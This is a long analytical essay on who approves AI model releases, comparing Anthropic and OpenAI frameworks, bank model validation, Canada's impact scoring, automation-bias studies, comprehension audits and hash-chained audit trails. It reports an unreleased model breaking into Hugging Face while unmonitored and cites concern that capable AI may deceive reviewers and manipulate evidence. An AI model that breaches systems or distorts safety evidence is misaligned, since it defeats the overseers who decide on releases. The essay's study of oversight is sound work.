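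About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This review explicitly does not assess whether the decisions were right. In a 2024 internal review, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations hadn't used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged that neither problem posed more than minimal risk. A procedural check would easily catch the delay, but it takes a technical reviewer to notice the missing techniques, and leaving them out can make a dangerous model look harmless.

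The same officer helps to propose changes to the policy, interprets it, approves deployments under it and receives complaints about breaches, duties that an accountant would want to separate. The policy partly compensates for this. The board has to approve changes, staff can raise a breach with an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a director. At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report. They may be a better check than an outside reviewer who visits once, because they can compare the report with what they see at work, though they depend on the company for their salaries.

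### OpenAI: advisers who cannot block

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between advising on a release and accepting its risks. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are not good enough. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks".

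Under Appendix B of the framework, the advisory group has no veto, and leadership can decide without it so that it can't "filibuster". This has some merit, because a committee that can stop a release by never finishing its work has a veto it doesn't have to justify. But the same clause would let the chief executive release a model before the advisers had finished reading. A company could solve both problems by giving the advisers a deadline and requiring written reasons from a chief executive who acts before it.

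Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, so an adviser who wants another term has some reason not to object too often. But regular turnover brings in people who haven't yet become used to agreeing.

A committee of the board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are weaker than approval, because the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing. The difference would be small for the mortgage assistant, which the bank can switch off in minutes, but it is much larger for a model that has already helped someone build a weapon, because reversing the release would not undo that harm.

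OpenAI also considers marginal risk. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are more concrete than Anthropic's, but they don't require special board approval.

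Automated scores influence how much internal review a model receives. If a model scores below the levels that OpenAI sets in advance, the advisers may conclude that it isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. A misleadingly low score can therefore prevent the closer examination that might have exposed the error.

The approver must decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. This vague standard leaves room for good judgement, but it also makes it hard to show that the approver got it wrong.

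OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and still calls the older document the foundation of its approach. The newer one names no individual approver but refers to Appendix B for deployment decisions. The "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore informs a decision by the chief executive or a delegate. Appendix B gives no role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland. According to the newer framework, OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

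These arrangements are due to change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI's old framework states that the company expects to update it before any of its models reaches the "Critical" level, and that development of such a model should halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Some Astra work continued, however, under security requirements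 that OpenAI had drawn up only in the preceding weeks. That may have been the best available option, but it meant that the company was writing the standard while deciding what met it.

The August announcement also describes a different division of authority for emergencies. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity without having to convince the chief executive first. This seems right, because a mistaken pause is usually much easier to undo than a mistaken release, so a company can let far more people stop a model than release one.

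OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. An approver would then have to decide well before release. That makes sense for models that can cause harm during training. OpenAI is still working on the rules.

Any approver also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of that team in July, which OpenAI disputes. If the newspaper is right, the written decision procedure could stay the same even though the people who carried out its first step had moved elsewhere.

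### Independent validation in banks

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer because they use statistical models to price loans and predict losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Even skilled reviewers are likely to be ignored if they lack influence, and they have little reason to look for faults if their bonuses depend on the model.

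The guidance therefore calls for independent validation by people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They examine the theory and data behind the model, monitor how it performs and compare its predictions with what happened. The developers can do some of this work, but someone independent has to review it critically. At the mortgage bank, a validator would invent new customers, some of them with leased cars, instead of rereading the replies to the engineers' 200 customers. People at both AI companies review the evidence, but neither approval procedure requires them to be independent of the team that built the model.

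Under SR 11-7, banks should also keep an inventory of the models they use, are developing or have recently retired. The inventory helps them find models that nobody submitted for approval. For example, a branch manager who starts using a chatbot paid for with a company credit card bypasses the approval process, and the bank will find out only if somebody compares the inventory with what staff are actually using.

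In April 2026 the US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised model guidance that excludes generative AI. An American bank would still have a general duty to manage the risks of a generative mortgage assistant, but the guidance doesn't cover how. In contrast, the Canadian financial regulator's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly covers AI. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of models, rate each model's risk, and match the intensity of review and oversight to that rating.

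That matching matters because full validation is slow, as it was at the large bank De Jesus described. If every prompt edit needs a validator, staff will either stop improving the assistant or bypass the validator.

### Canada: a score that chooses the approver

Canada's federal government adjusts its approval requirements to the stakes. Before a department uses an automated system to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This questionnaire covers matters such as how serious and how reversible the effects of a decision are. It also covers measures to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias.

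The risk answers produce a raw score $Q$, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. The answers about protective measures produce a mitigation score $M$, also a percentage. The final score $S$ is

$$S = \begin{cases} Q & \text{if } M < 80\% \\ 0.85\,Q & \text{if } M \geq 80\% \end{cases}$$

The final score puts the system at one of four levels, which determine how much outside review it needs and who has to approve it:

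| Level | Score | Peer review | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

The experts can come from other government bodies, universities or specialist firms, for example. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

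The Canadian score is put to better use than the bank's in one respect. It determines who must review and approve the system, whereas the bank uses $R$ to decide whether a version passes. At the upper levels, a senior person still has to make the decision even if the Canadian score is somewhat off.

A weakness of this scoring method is that a one-point difference in the mitigation score can change who must approve a system. A system with a raw score of 58% and a mitigation score of 79% stays at 58% and needs the deputy head's approval. With a mitigation score of 80%, its final score falls to 49.3%, which puts it at Level II, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. The reduction is the same whether or not the mitigation measures address the system's worst risk. The department also answers the questionnaire itself, so people who want the system influence how senior its approver will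 be. Departments have to publish the results, which lets outsiders object to an implausible answer.

The mortgage bank could use the idea without the formula. Its gate could handle prompt edits, the head of lending could approve a new language model, and the chief executive could decide whether the assistant may start making lending decisions. The approver would then depend on how the change could affect customers, which the bank knows before it runs any test.

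### Approvers with a stake in the launch

At both AI companies, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague, or delegates it. But chief executives want their products to launch. A delay immediately costs the company money, while the harm from a bad release is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on people outside the company. Even an honest approver can slightly overestimate the strength of the arguments for release.

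David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argues in the essay that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as systems become more capable. Robinson repeated the criticism of OpenAI's culture a week later in a radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

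If Robinson is right, OpenAI could follow every step of Appendix B and still give its advisers too little time to think. This would be hard to fix by changing the reporting structure, and an annual check of procedures would not detect it.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. As evidence, it can point to the research time it lost during the pauses in August and to its new monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. But most of these measures followed a breach in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This fits the pattern Robinson describes, in which problems are fixed afterwards. Astra supports OpenAI's claim better, because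 the company imposed extra restrictions when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for Astra to do damage.

Robinson's account is one insider's judgement of a culture, and the quoted parts don't show that leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group on any particular release. Outsiders could judge the dispute better if OpenAI published how often leadership departs from the group's advice. The framework already commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning internally.

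Keeping the approver inside the organisation also has advantages. An executive, unlike an outsider, can order more tests, reassign engineers and shut a model down. An outside approver who gains nothing from a release but is blamed for an accident may refuse too often. The company could also use an outside approval to avoid responsibility, much as people can use a risk score.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) argues for having outsiders check the person who approves a release rather than replace her. It proposes giving auditors deep and secure access to information that developers don't publish, so that they can verify developers' claims about safety and security and assess their practices against standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive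 the auditors. An auditor with that access could find out whether the approver's advisers had received the worst test results, which no reader of a published report can do.

The main difficulty is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a commercial interest in keeping the developer happy, and so has a conflict of interest similar to the approver's. Anthropic's rule that the trust must approve outside reviewers is a partial remedy, and a regulator could go further by assigning the auditors. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should give some idea of how well auditors resist this pressure when developers pay them. OpenAI evidently sees the problem too, since its arrangement with its four outside assessors has protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

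An auditor at the mortgage bank might start by asking how often the head of lending has refused a release. If she has approved fifty versions in a row, they may all have been good, or she may approve whatever she is sent. The auditor would have to open some of the files and check what information the head of lending had when she approved them.

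## What makes human review more than a signature

Suppose the auditor opens one of the fifty files and finds a score of 4.4, the word "pass" and a reviewer's signature. The signature suggests that the reviewer had the file in front of her, but it doesn't show whether she could have caught a bad version, or whether the bank would have listened if she had.

### Six conditions an auditor can check

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the power to do so. They also need time, resources and clear responsibilities. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI in healthcare, similarly reports that clinicians' presence achieves little unless they have knowledge, room to think, authority and a real chance to step in. These ideas translate into six conditions for reviewing a model before release.

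| Condition | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Whether a release stops when the reviewer refuses it, and whether this has ever happened |
| Access to raw results | Whether she can open any test reply without asking the team that built the model |
| Competence | Whether she finds the faults in a file that someone has prepared to test her |
| Time | Her available hours divided by the number of files |
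| Independence | Whether her pay or her manager's depends on the launch, and whether she knew the score before she formed a view |
| A duty to give reasons | Whether every decision, including every pass, has written reasons that cite particular evidence |

A reviewer without authority can find the missing car payments and report them, but can't stop the version from being released. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. It also puts the reviewer in Elish's moral crumple zone.

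Without the raw results, she can check only that 4.4 is less than 5. People who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) often have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the agent asked the user to approve a command without showing what it would do to their files.

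A competent review may need more than one person. An engineer who doesn't know that lenders count car leases as debts will see nothing wrong with a reply that ignores one. A loan officer will spot the omission but may not realise that tests this small can't show that the assistant's true $R$ is below 5.

The reviewer with forty reports a day lacked time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also admitted giving up on reading the logs of what an agent had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A reviewer can't catch a fault in a reply she never read. However, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it is unclear whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes, and the answer may depend on the task.

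A reviewer's independence is partly financial. Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies like itself. But a reviewer with no stake in the launch can still be swayed by the score if she reads it first and then looks for evidence that fits. And if she never has to give reasons, nobody can tell which of her approvals were careful.

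### How much a reviewer adds

Imagine 100 candidate models, 10 of them unsafe. The score misses 20% of the unsafe ones, so 2 pass wrongly. A reviewer who independently catches half of those leaves 1 unsafe model in use. A reviewer who mostly defers to the score and catches only a tenth leaves 1.8:

$$10 \times 0.20 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.20 \times (1 - 0.1) = 1.8$$

In this calculation, "catches half" means the reviewer catches half of the unsafe models that the score missed. A reviewer might be able to identify 5 of the 10 unsafe models on her own, but if the score has already stopped those 5, she adds nothing and the 2 that the score missed still get through.

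A reviewer's accuracy doesn't show whether she examines the files or just signs them. If the score passes all 90 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, she would be right about 98% of the time by signing all 92 files.

The bank could test its reviewer by adding faulty files to her pile, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If it plants ten faulty files that have passed the gate, a reviewer who catches half of such faults will find at least three about 95% of the time, while one who catches a tenth will do so only about 7% of the time. The bank would have to remove the planted files before anyone released them, and the reviewer would need to know that such tests happen.

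### How readily people defer to a machine

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions about one case at a time, such as one patient or defendant, and very little concerns approving a model that will handle thousands of cases.

In the classic experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call these mistakes errors of omission and errors of commission. A release reviewer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a fault because no test flagged it, and an error of commission if she sees bad replies but signs anyway because the model got a passing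 score.

People can also ignore a risk score. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider one when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed their bail decisions at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. How people behave in the first month of a new procedure may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in the third year.

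More recent results vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations of the AI's output gave no significant protection. Training in AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could use advice from ChatGPT, and those who got flawed advice scored significantly lower.

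Other researchers find much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

Who takes part may explain some of the difference. Nine of 13 studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. This is encouraging for a bank that uses loan officers as reviewers, but many of the radiologists followed the wrong suggestions even though they were also experts doing a familiar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the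 effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The evidence closest to a release gate comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell from about 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Meanwhile, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

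Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habit than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if there were less to criticise. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period, so the data can't distinguish habit from justified trust. In October, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of automation bias among people who review AI-written code. No experiment appears to have tested people who read a model's evaluation results and then decide whether to release it.

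### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the policies do harm, because people can't do what the policies expect of them and the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes Green's proposed remedy, "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight". Under this approach, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work.

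Suppose the bank loosens its threshold for the 100 models because a person now reviews every pass, and the score misses 40% of the ten unsafe models instead of 20%. Four unsafe models then reach the reviewer. If she catches half of them, two get through, the same number as under the old threshold without her. If she catches only a tenth, 3.6 get through on average, and the bank can advertise human review even though its customers are worse off than before it hired her.

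Defenders of oversight reply that Green describes bad oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have training and enough authority to challenge a system's output, with closer oversight where the risk is higher. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they accept that people may be unable to achieve this in some settings. These defenders concede much of Green's point about existing practice. The remaining dispute is about how often an organisation can meet the conditions, and the bank can measure that with planted files.

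Release review allows more time per case than most of the oversight that Green criticises. The reviewer has one file and perhaps a day, while an official who checks an algorithm's decisions may have hundreds of cases and a few minutes for each. The bank loses this advantage if it gives the reviewer forty files. A careful review before release is close to the institutional justification Green asks for.

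### A review, step by step

Suppose the reviewer has one day to review the new version of the mortgage assistant. A program gives her the 12 replies that the AI judge failed, mixed with 52 that it passed, and hides the verdicts. She grades the replies and writes down whether she would release this version, and why, before she sees the score.

Some evidence supports having reviewers record their own view first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. But this step doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, then discussed them with a language model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but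 the model alone was right 75% of the time. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

She reads passes because the judge's worst mistakes are among them. If she read only the 12 failures, she could find out where the judge had been too harsh but not where it had been too lenient. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people graded 450 answers about data analysis without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. Of the 225 answers the judge had marked correct, 22 were wrong, and of the 225 it had marked incorrect, 9 were right. A similar check in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) found agreement on 261 of 272 results, and none of the 11 disagreements changed whether a claim counted as supported. How much a bank needs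 to read therefore depends on how accurate its judge is.

The sample size of 52 comes from the bank's case. With the judge's error rates from the earlier example, about 7 of its 188 passes are really failures. A random sample of 52 passes has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has a 71% chance. Reviewing the 52 passes and 12 failures at five minutes each takes her five hours and 20 minutes.

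Next she checks that the version the engineers tested is the one the bank will release, with the same model, prompt, tools, documents and settings. A program can compare these more reliably than she can, so she confirms that it ran and asks about any differences. This step doesn't need an experiment to justify it, because if the versions differ, the test results are for a system the bank won't release.

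She then sorts the failures by cause and by how much harm each could do. Twelve unrelated failures would suggest that the assistant is a little unreliable. But if seven of the twelve leave out car payments, the assistant has one serious fault that will affect every customer with a car loan, and an engineer may be able to fix it that afternoon.

Next, the reviewer looks for what nobody tested. She might compare the test questions with last month's complaints and notice that none of the invented customers leases a car, or that nobody compared the advice given to customers with different surnames. For each omission, she can ask for a new test, recommend restricting the assistant or tell the approver that the risk is unknown. Sorting failures and looking for omissions are sensible, but apparently no experiment has measured how many bad releases they prevent.

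The reviewer might also ask a colleague to write the best case against the release. Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made those participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. This approach may still suit a release reviewer, who is there mainly to catch wrong scores.

Finally, she writes her reasons, whether she recommends release or refusal. Many organisations require reasons only for refusals, which makes approval easier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer. Earlier work by Mosier and colleagues (1996) also supports making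 reviewers answer for their decisions, since people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bonuses may not have the same effect, since those that Beck and colleagues offered for good performance made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which is a reason not to choose only reviewers who are enthusiastic about the product.

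### When a person has to look

The bank could require this kind of review for every release or only for some.

| When review is required | What the rule is good at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | Leaves no release unseen | Faults that tired reviewers overlook |
| High-risk releases | Puts the time where harm would be greatest | Changes that someone wrongly labelled low-risk |
| Scores near the threshold | Catches versions that may have passed by luck | Faults that the tests don't measure, which can come with an excellent score |
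| Random samples | Shows how often the gate is wrong | Most individual bad versions |

Having a person review everything can weaken oversight when there are too many actions to check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to approve with one that sends five hundred. In the second case, the person is tired by the three-hundredth approval and keeps clicking, so a dangerous action gets through. The paper's results come from modelling, not a study of people, but companies report the same worry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic told the US government that approval fatigue is a central weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

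If the bank reviewed a random tenth of the 92 passing models and the reviewer caught half of the unsafe ones in her sample, she would stop only 0.1 of the 2 unsafe models on average. The sample is still worth reviewing because it is the only option in the table that gives a fair estimate of how often automatic passes are wrong.

These options can be combined by letting automation block a release but requiring a person to approve one. This makes it easier to stop a release than to approve one because a mistaken block is usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval, which is also the reason for OpenAI's emergency pauses. It also spares people from reviewing versions that have clearly failed. Engineers who think a block is mistaken can ask the approver for a waiver, a recorded exception with reasons and an end date.

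The best argument against the rule is that human review of small updates may stop few harmful edits while delaying all the others. Suppose the bank edits the assistant's prompt 200 times a year, and 1% of the edits are harmful. A gate that misses 20% of those two harmful edits lets through an average of 0.4 a year. A reviewer who catches half of the edits it misses would stop one harmful edit every five years, and one who catches a tenth would stop one every 25 years. Every edit would have to wait for her review, including those that fix bad advice.

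A reviewer who insists on approving everything may make the important approvals worse, because she has less time for each. If she has 400 hours a year for 200 edits and four major releases and splits them evenly, she can spend just under two hours on each, enough to read about 23 replies. If the edits pass automatically, she has 100 hours for each major release.

This argument seems right for low-risk edits, but it depends on labeling them correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. A new greeting is low-risk by those standards, but even a one-sentence instruction about how to treat debts is not, because a couple can't undo a bid on a house. Small changes can also add up. If ten edits each raise the rate of bad advice by half a percentage point, the rate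 rises by five points, even though no single edit looks alarming. The gate should therefore compare each edit with the last version that a person reviewed, and the bank should still review a random sample.

Automatic passes for such edits are still compatible with the rule if a named approver has accepted their risk in advance.

### When AI writes the analysis

A reviewer with a day for each file will be tempted to ask an AI for a summary, and the engineers may already have used AI to write the report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI also writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

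The usual danger is that a fluent summary omits what matters. It might group the seven replies that ignored car payments under "minor omissions", and the reviewer would have no reason to open them. Checking the model's answers doesn't always help. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

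The form of an explanation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow its errors when it listed possible diagnoses. Outside ratings of the advice may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which combined assessments from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the answers.

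For the bank, this suggests a report that links every claim to the replies behind it. The reviewer should choose her sample with a simple random draw, so that the AI that wrote the report doesn't also decide what she reads. She can recount a few of the figures herself.

The most capable models might also distort the evidence on purpose. According to Anthropic's policy, by the time AI can automate the work of whole research teams, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for analyses of threats from AI, including careful thought about whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following it alone.

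The policy doesn't specify what such a standard would require. Presumably it would include records that the model under review couldn't alter, and some results that people had reproduced without its help. A second AI could check the first, but two similar models may miss the same problems or be open to the same manipulation. A person who reads only the second AI's summary is still relying on an AI's account without checking it.

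### Testing whether people understand what they approve

Bodkin and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, the comprehension audit, in October 2026. Independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering work and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The audit tests how well those people understand the work, not the quality of the work.

The auditors first study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. Team members can use AI to find and display documents but not to answer the questions. At least one person must give an adequate answer on each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

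The audit results in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

A company can't audit everything, but it can detect a widespread problem with a modest sample. If each audit independently has a chance $f$ of finding a failure, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one is

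$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would need other clues about where to look.

Formal review can continue while each line of code gets less scrutiny, as Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to June 2026, but comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their earlier level. For changes with detected AI use, they fell to 36%. Reviewers may care less, or they may be working as hard as before on far more code, since the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%.

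Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried comprehension audits in practice and that the grading rules are immature. Auditors could go easy on a company that pays them, and a failed audit could turn a junior engineer into a scapegoat. To address these risks, the proposal includes strict independence for auditors, a ban on retaliation, and grades for teams instead of individuals. The audits would also be expensive, because auditors need roughly the same expertise as the people they question. Even a team that understands a model thoroughly and gets a perfect result can accept too much risk.

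The mortgage bank could borrow the idea without a panel of frontier researchers. Its auditor could ask the reviewer and the head of lending, without notice, why 12 replies failed, what nobody tested and what would have made them refuse approval. Under the proposal, only their understanding when they approved the work counts, so the auditor would have to compare their answers with notes they wrote at the time.

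## What an audit trail records and how it shows tampering

Notes from the time of the approval help the auditor only if the bank still has them and nobody has rewritten them since. An audit trail is a way to ensure both. It records tests, changes and decisions in time order, in a form that lets others detect later alterations.

The bank will already have other records of version 12 of its assistant. Its servers' system logs show that the version went live at 14:02 and how long each reply took. Its engineers use an experiment tracker, a program that saves the settings, data and results of every training or test run so that they can repeat the run. They may also write a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses at the time of release. None of these normally shows who approved the version, on what conditions or over whose objections. Ojewale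 and colleagues point out that organisations often leave such information in tickets and email threads, from which investigators struggle to reconstruct a timeline.

In this design, the audit trail records decisions in the same sequence as technical events. An approval permits something, such as a new version or a wider launch. A waiver permits an exception to a requirement. An attestation states that something is true, such as that the evaluation was complete or that a licence allows the bank to use certain data. Each decision entry records the decision's owner, the reasons, the exact model or deployment it covers, any conditions and references to the supporting documents.

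After the manager lowered the accuracy requirement from 97% to 95%, the test report showed only a pass. The approver could instead have signed a waiver that recorded the failure, gave her reason for releasing the version anyway, required loan officers to confirm every quoted rate, and expired on 31 March. Anyone who read the audit trail later would then see both the failure and the exception.

### Capturing, storing and using events

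The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters run inside the tools that engineers already use and write an entry for each event, such as the end of an evaluation or a change to a prompt. People record their own decisions through a form with fields for the owner, the reasons and the scope. The store layer adds each entry to the end of the trail and never edits old ones. In the use layer, an auditor picks out the entries for one model or deployment, compares versions and checks whether anyone has altered the trail. The bank can also log which entries the auditor views.

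Every entry has the same core fields:

- an identifier for the event, and the time
- the system involved, and the person or program that acted
- the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free field for details
- two hashes, which link the entry to the one before it, and an optional digital signature

An industry can add its own rules to these fields. For example, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that rules for high-risk systems might require an approval "in scope" before any completed deployment. An approval of version 11 would not cover version 12, and an approval for existing customers would not cover a launch to everybody. By itself, such a rule only exposes a breach after it has happened. To prevent one, the bank's pipeline would have to block any deployment that lacks a valid approval. That would add the missing human decision, as long as the pipeline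 can't write the approval itself.

Ojewale and colleagues also published a small open-source library as a proof of concept. It records training runs, datasets, requests to a deployed model and human decisions, and it checks the hashes. Engineers can use it to add a trail to common tools with a few lines of code. The paper describes the extra effort as modest but reports no measurements of cost or speed. It also doesn't test whether the trail withstands an attacker, whether it helps investigators reach better conclusions, or whether busy staff write useful reasons. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether a trail changes how people behave.

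### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, the function in the library, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it. For an evaluation $E_1$, an approval $E_2$ and a deployment $E_3$,

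$$h_1 = H(E_1, \text{GENESIS}) \qquad h_2 = H(E_2, h_1) \qquad h_3 = H(E_3, h_2)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and GENESIS is a fixed starting value. With invented four-character hashes, the trail for version 12 might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
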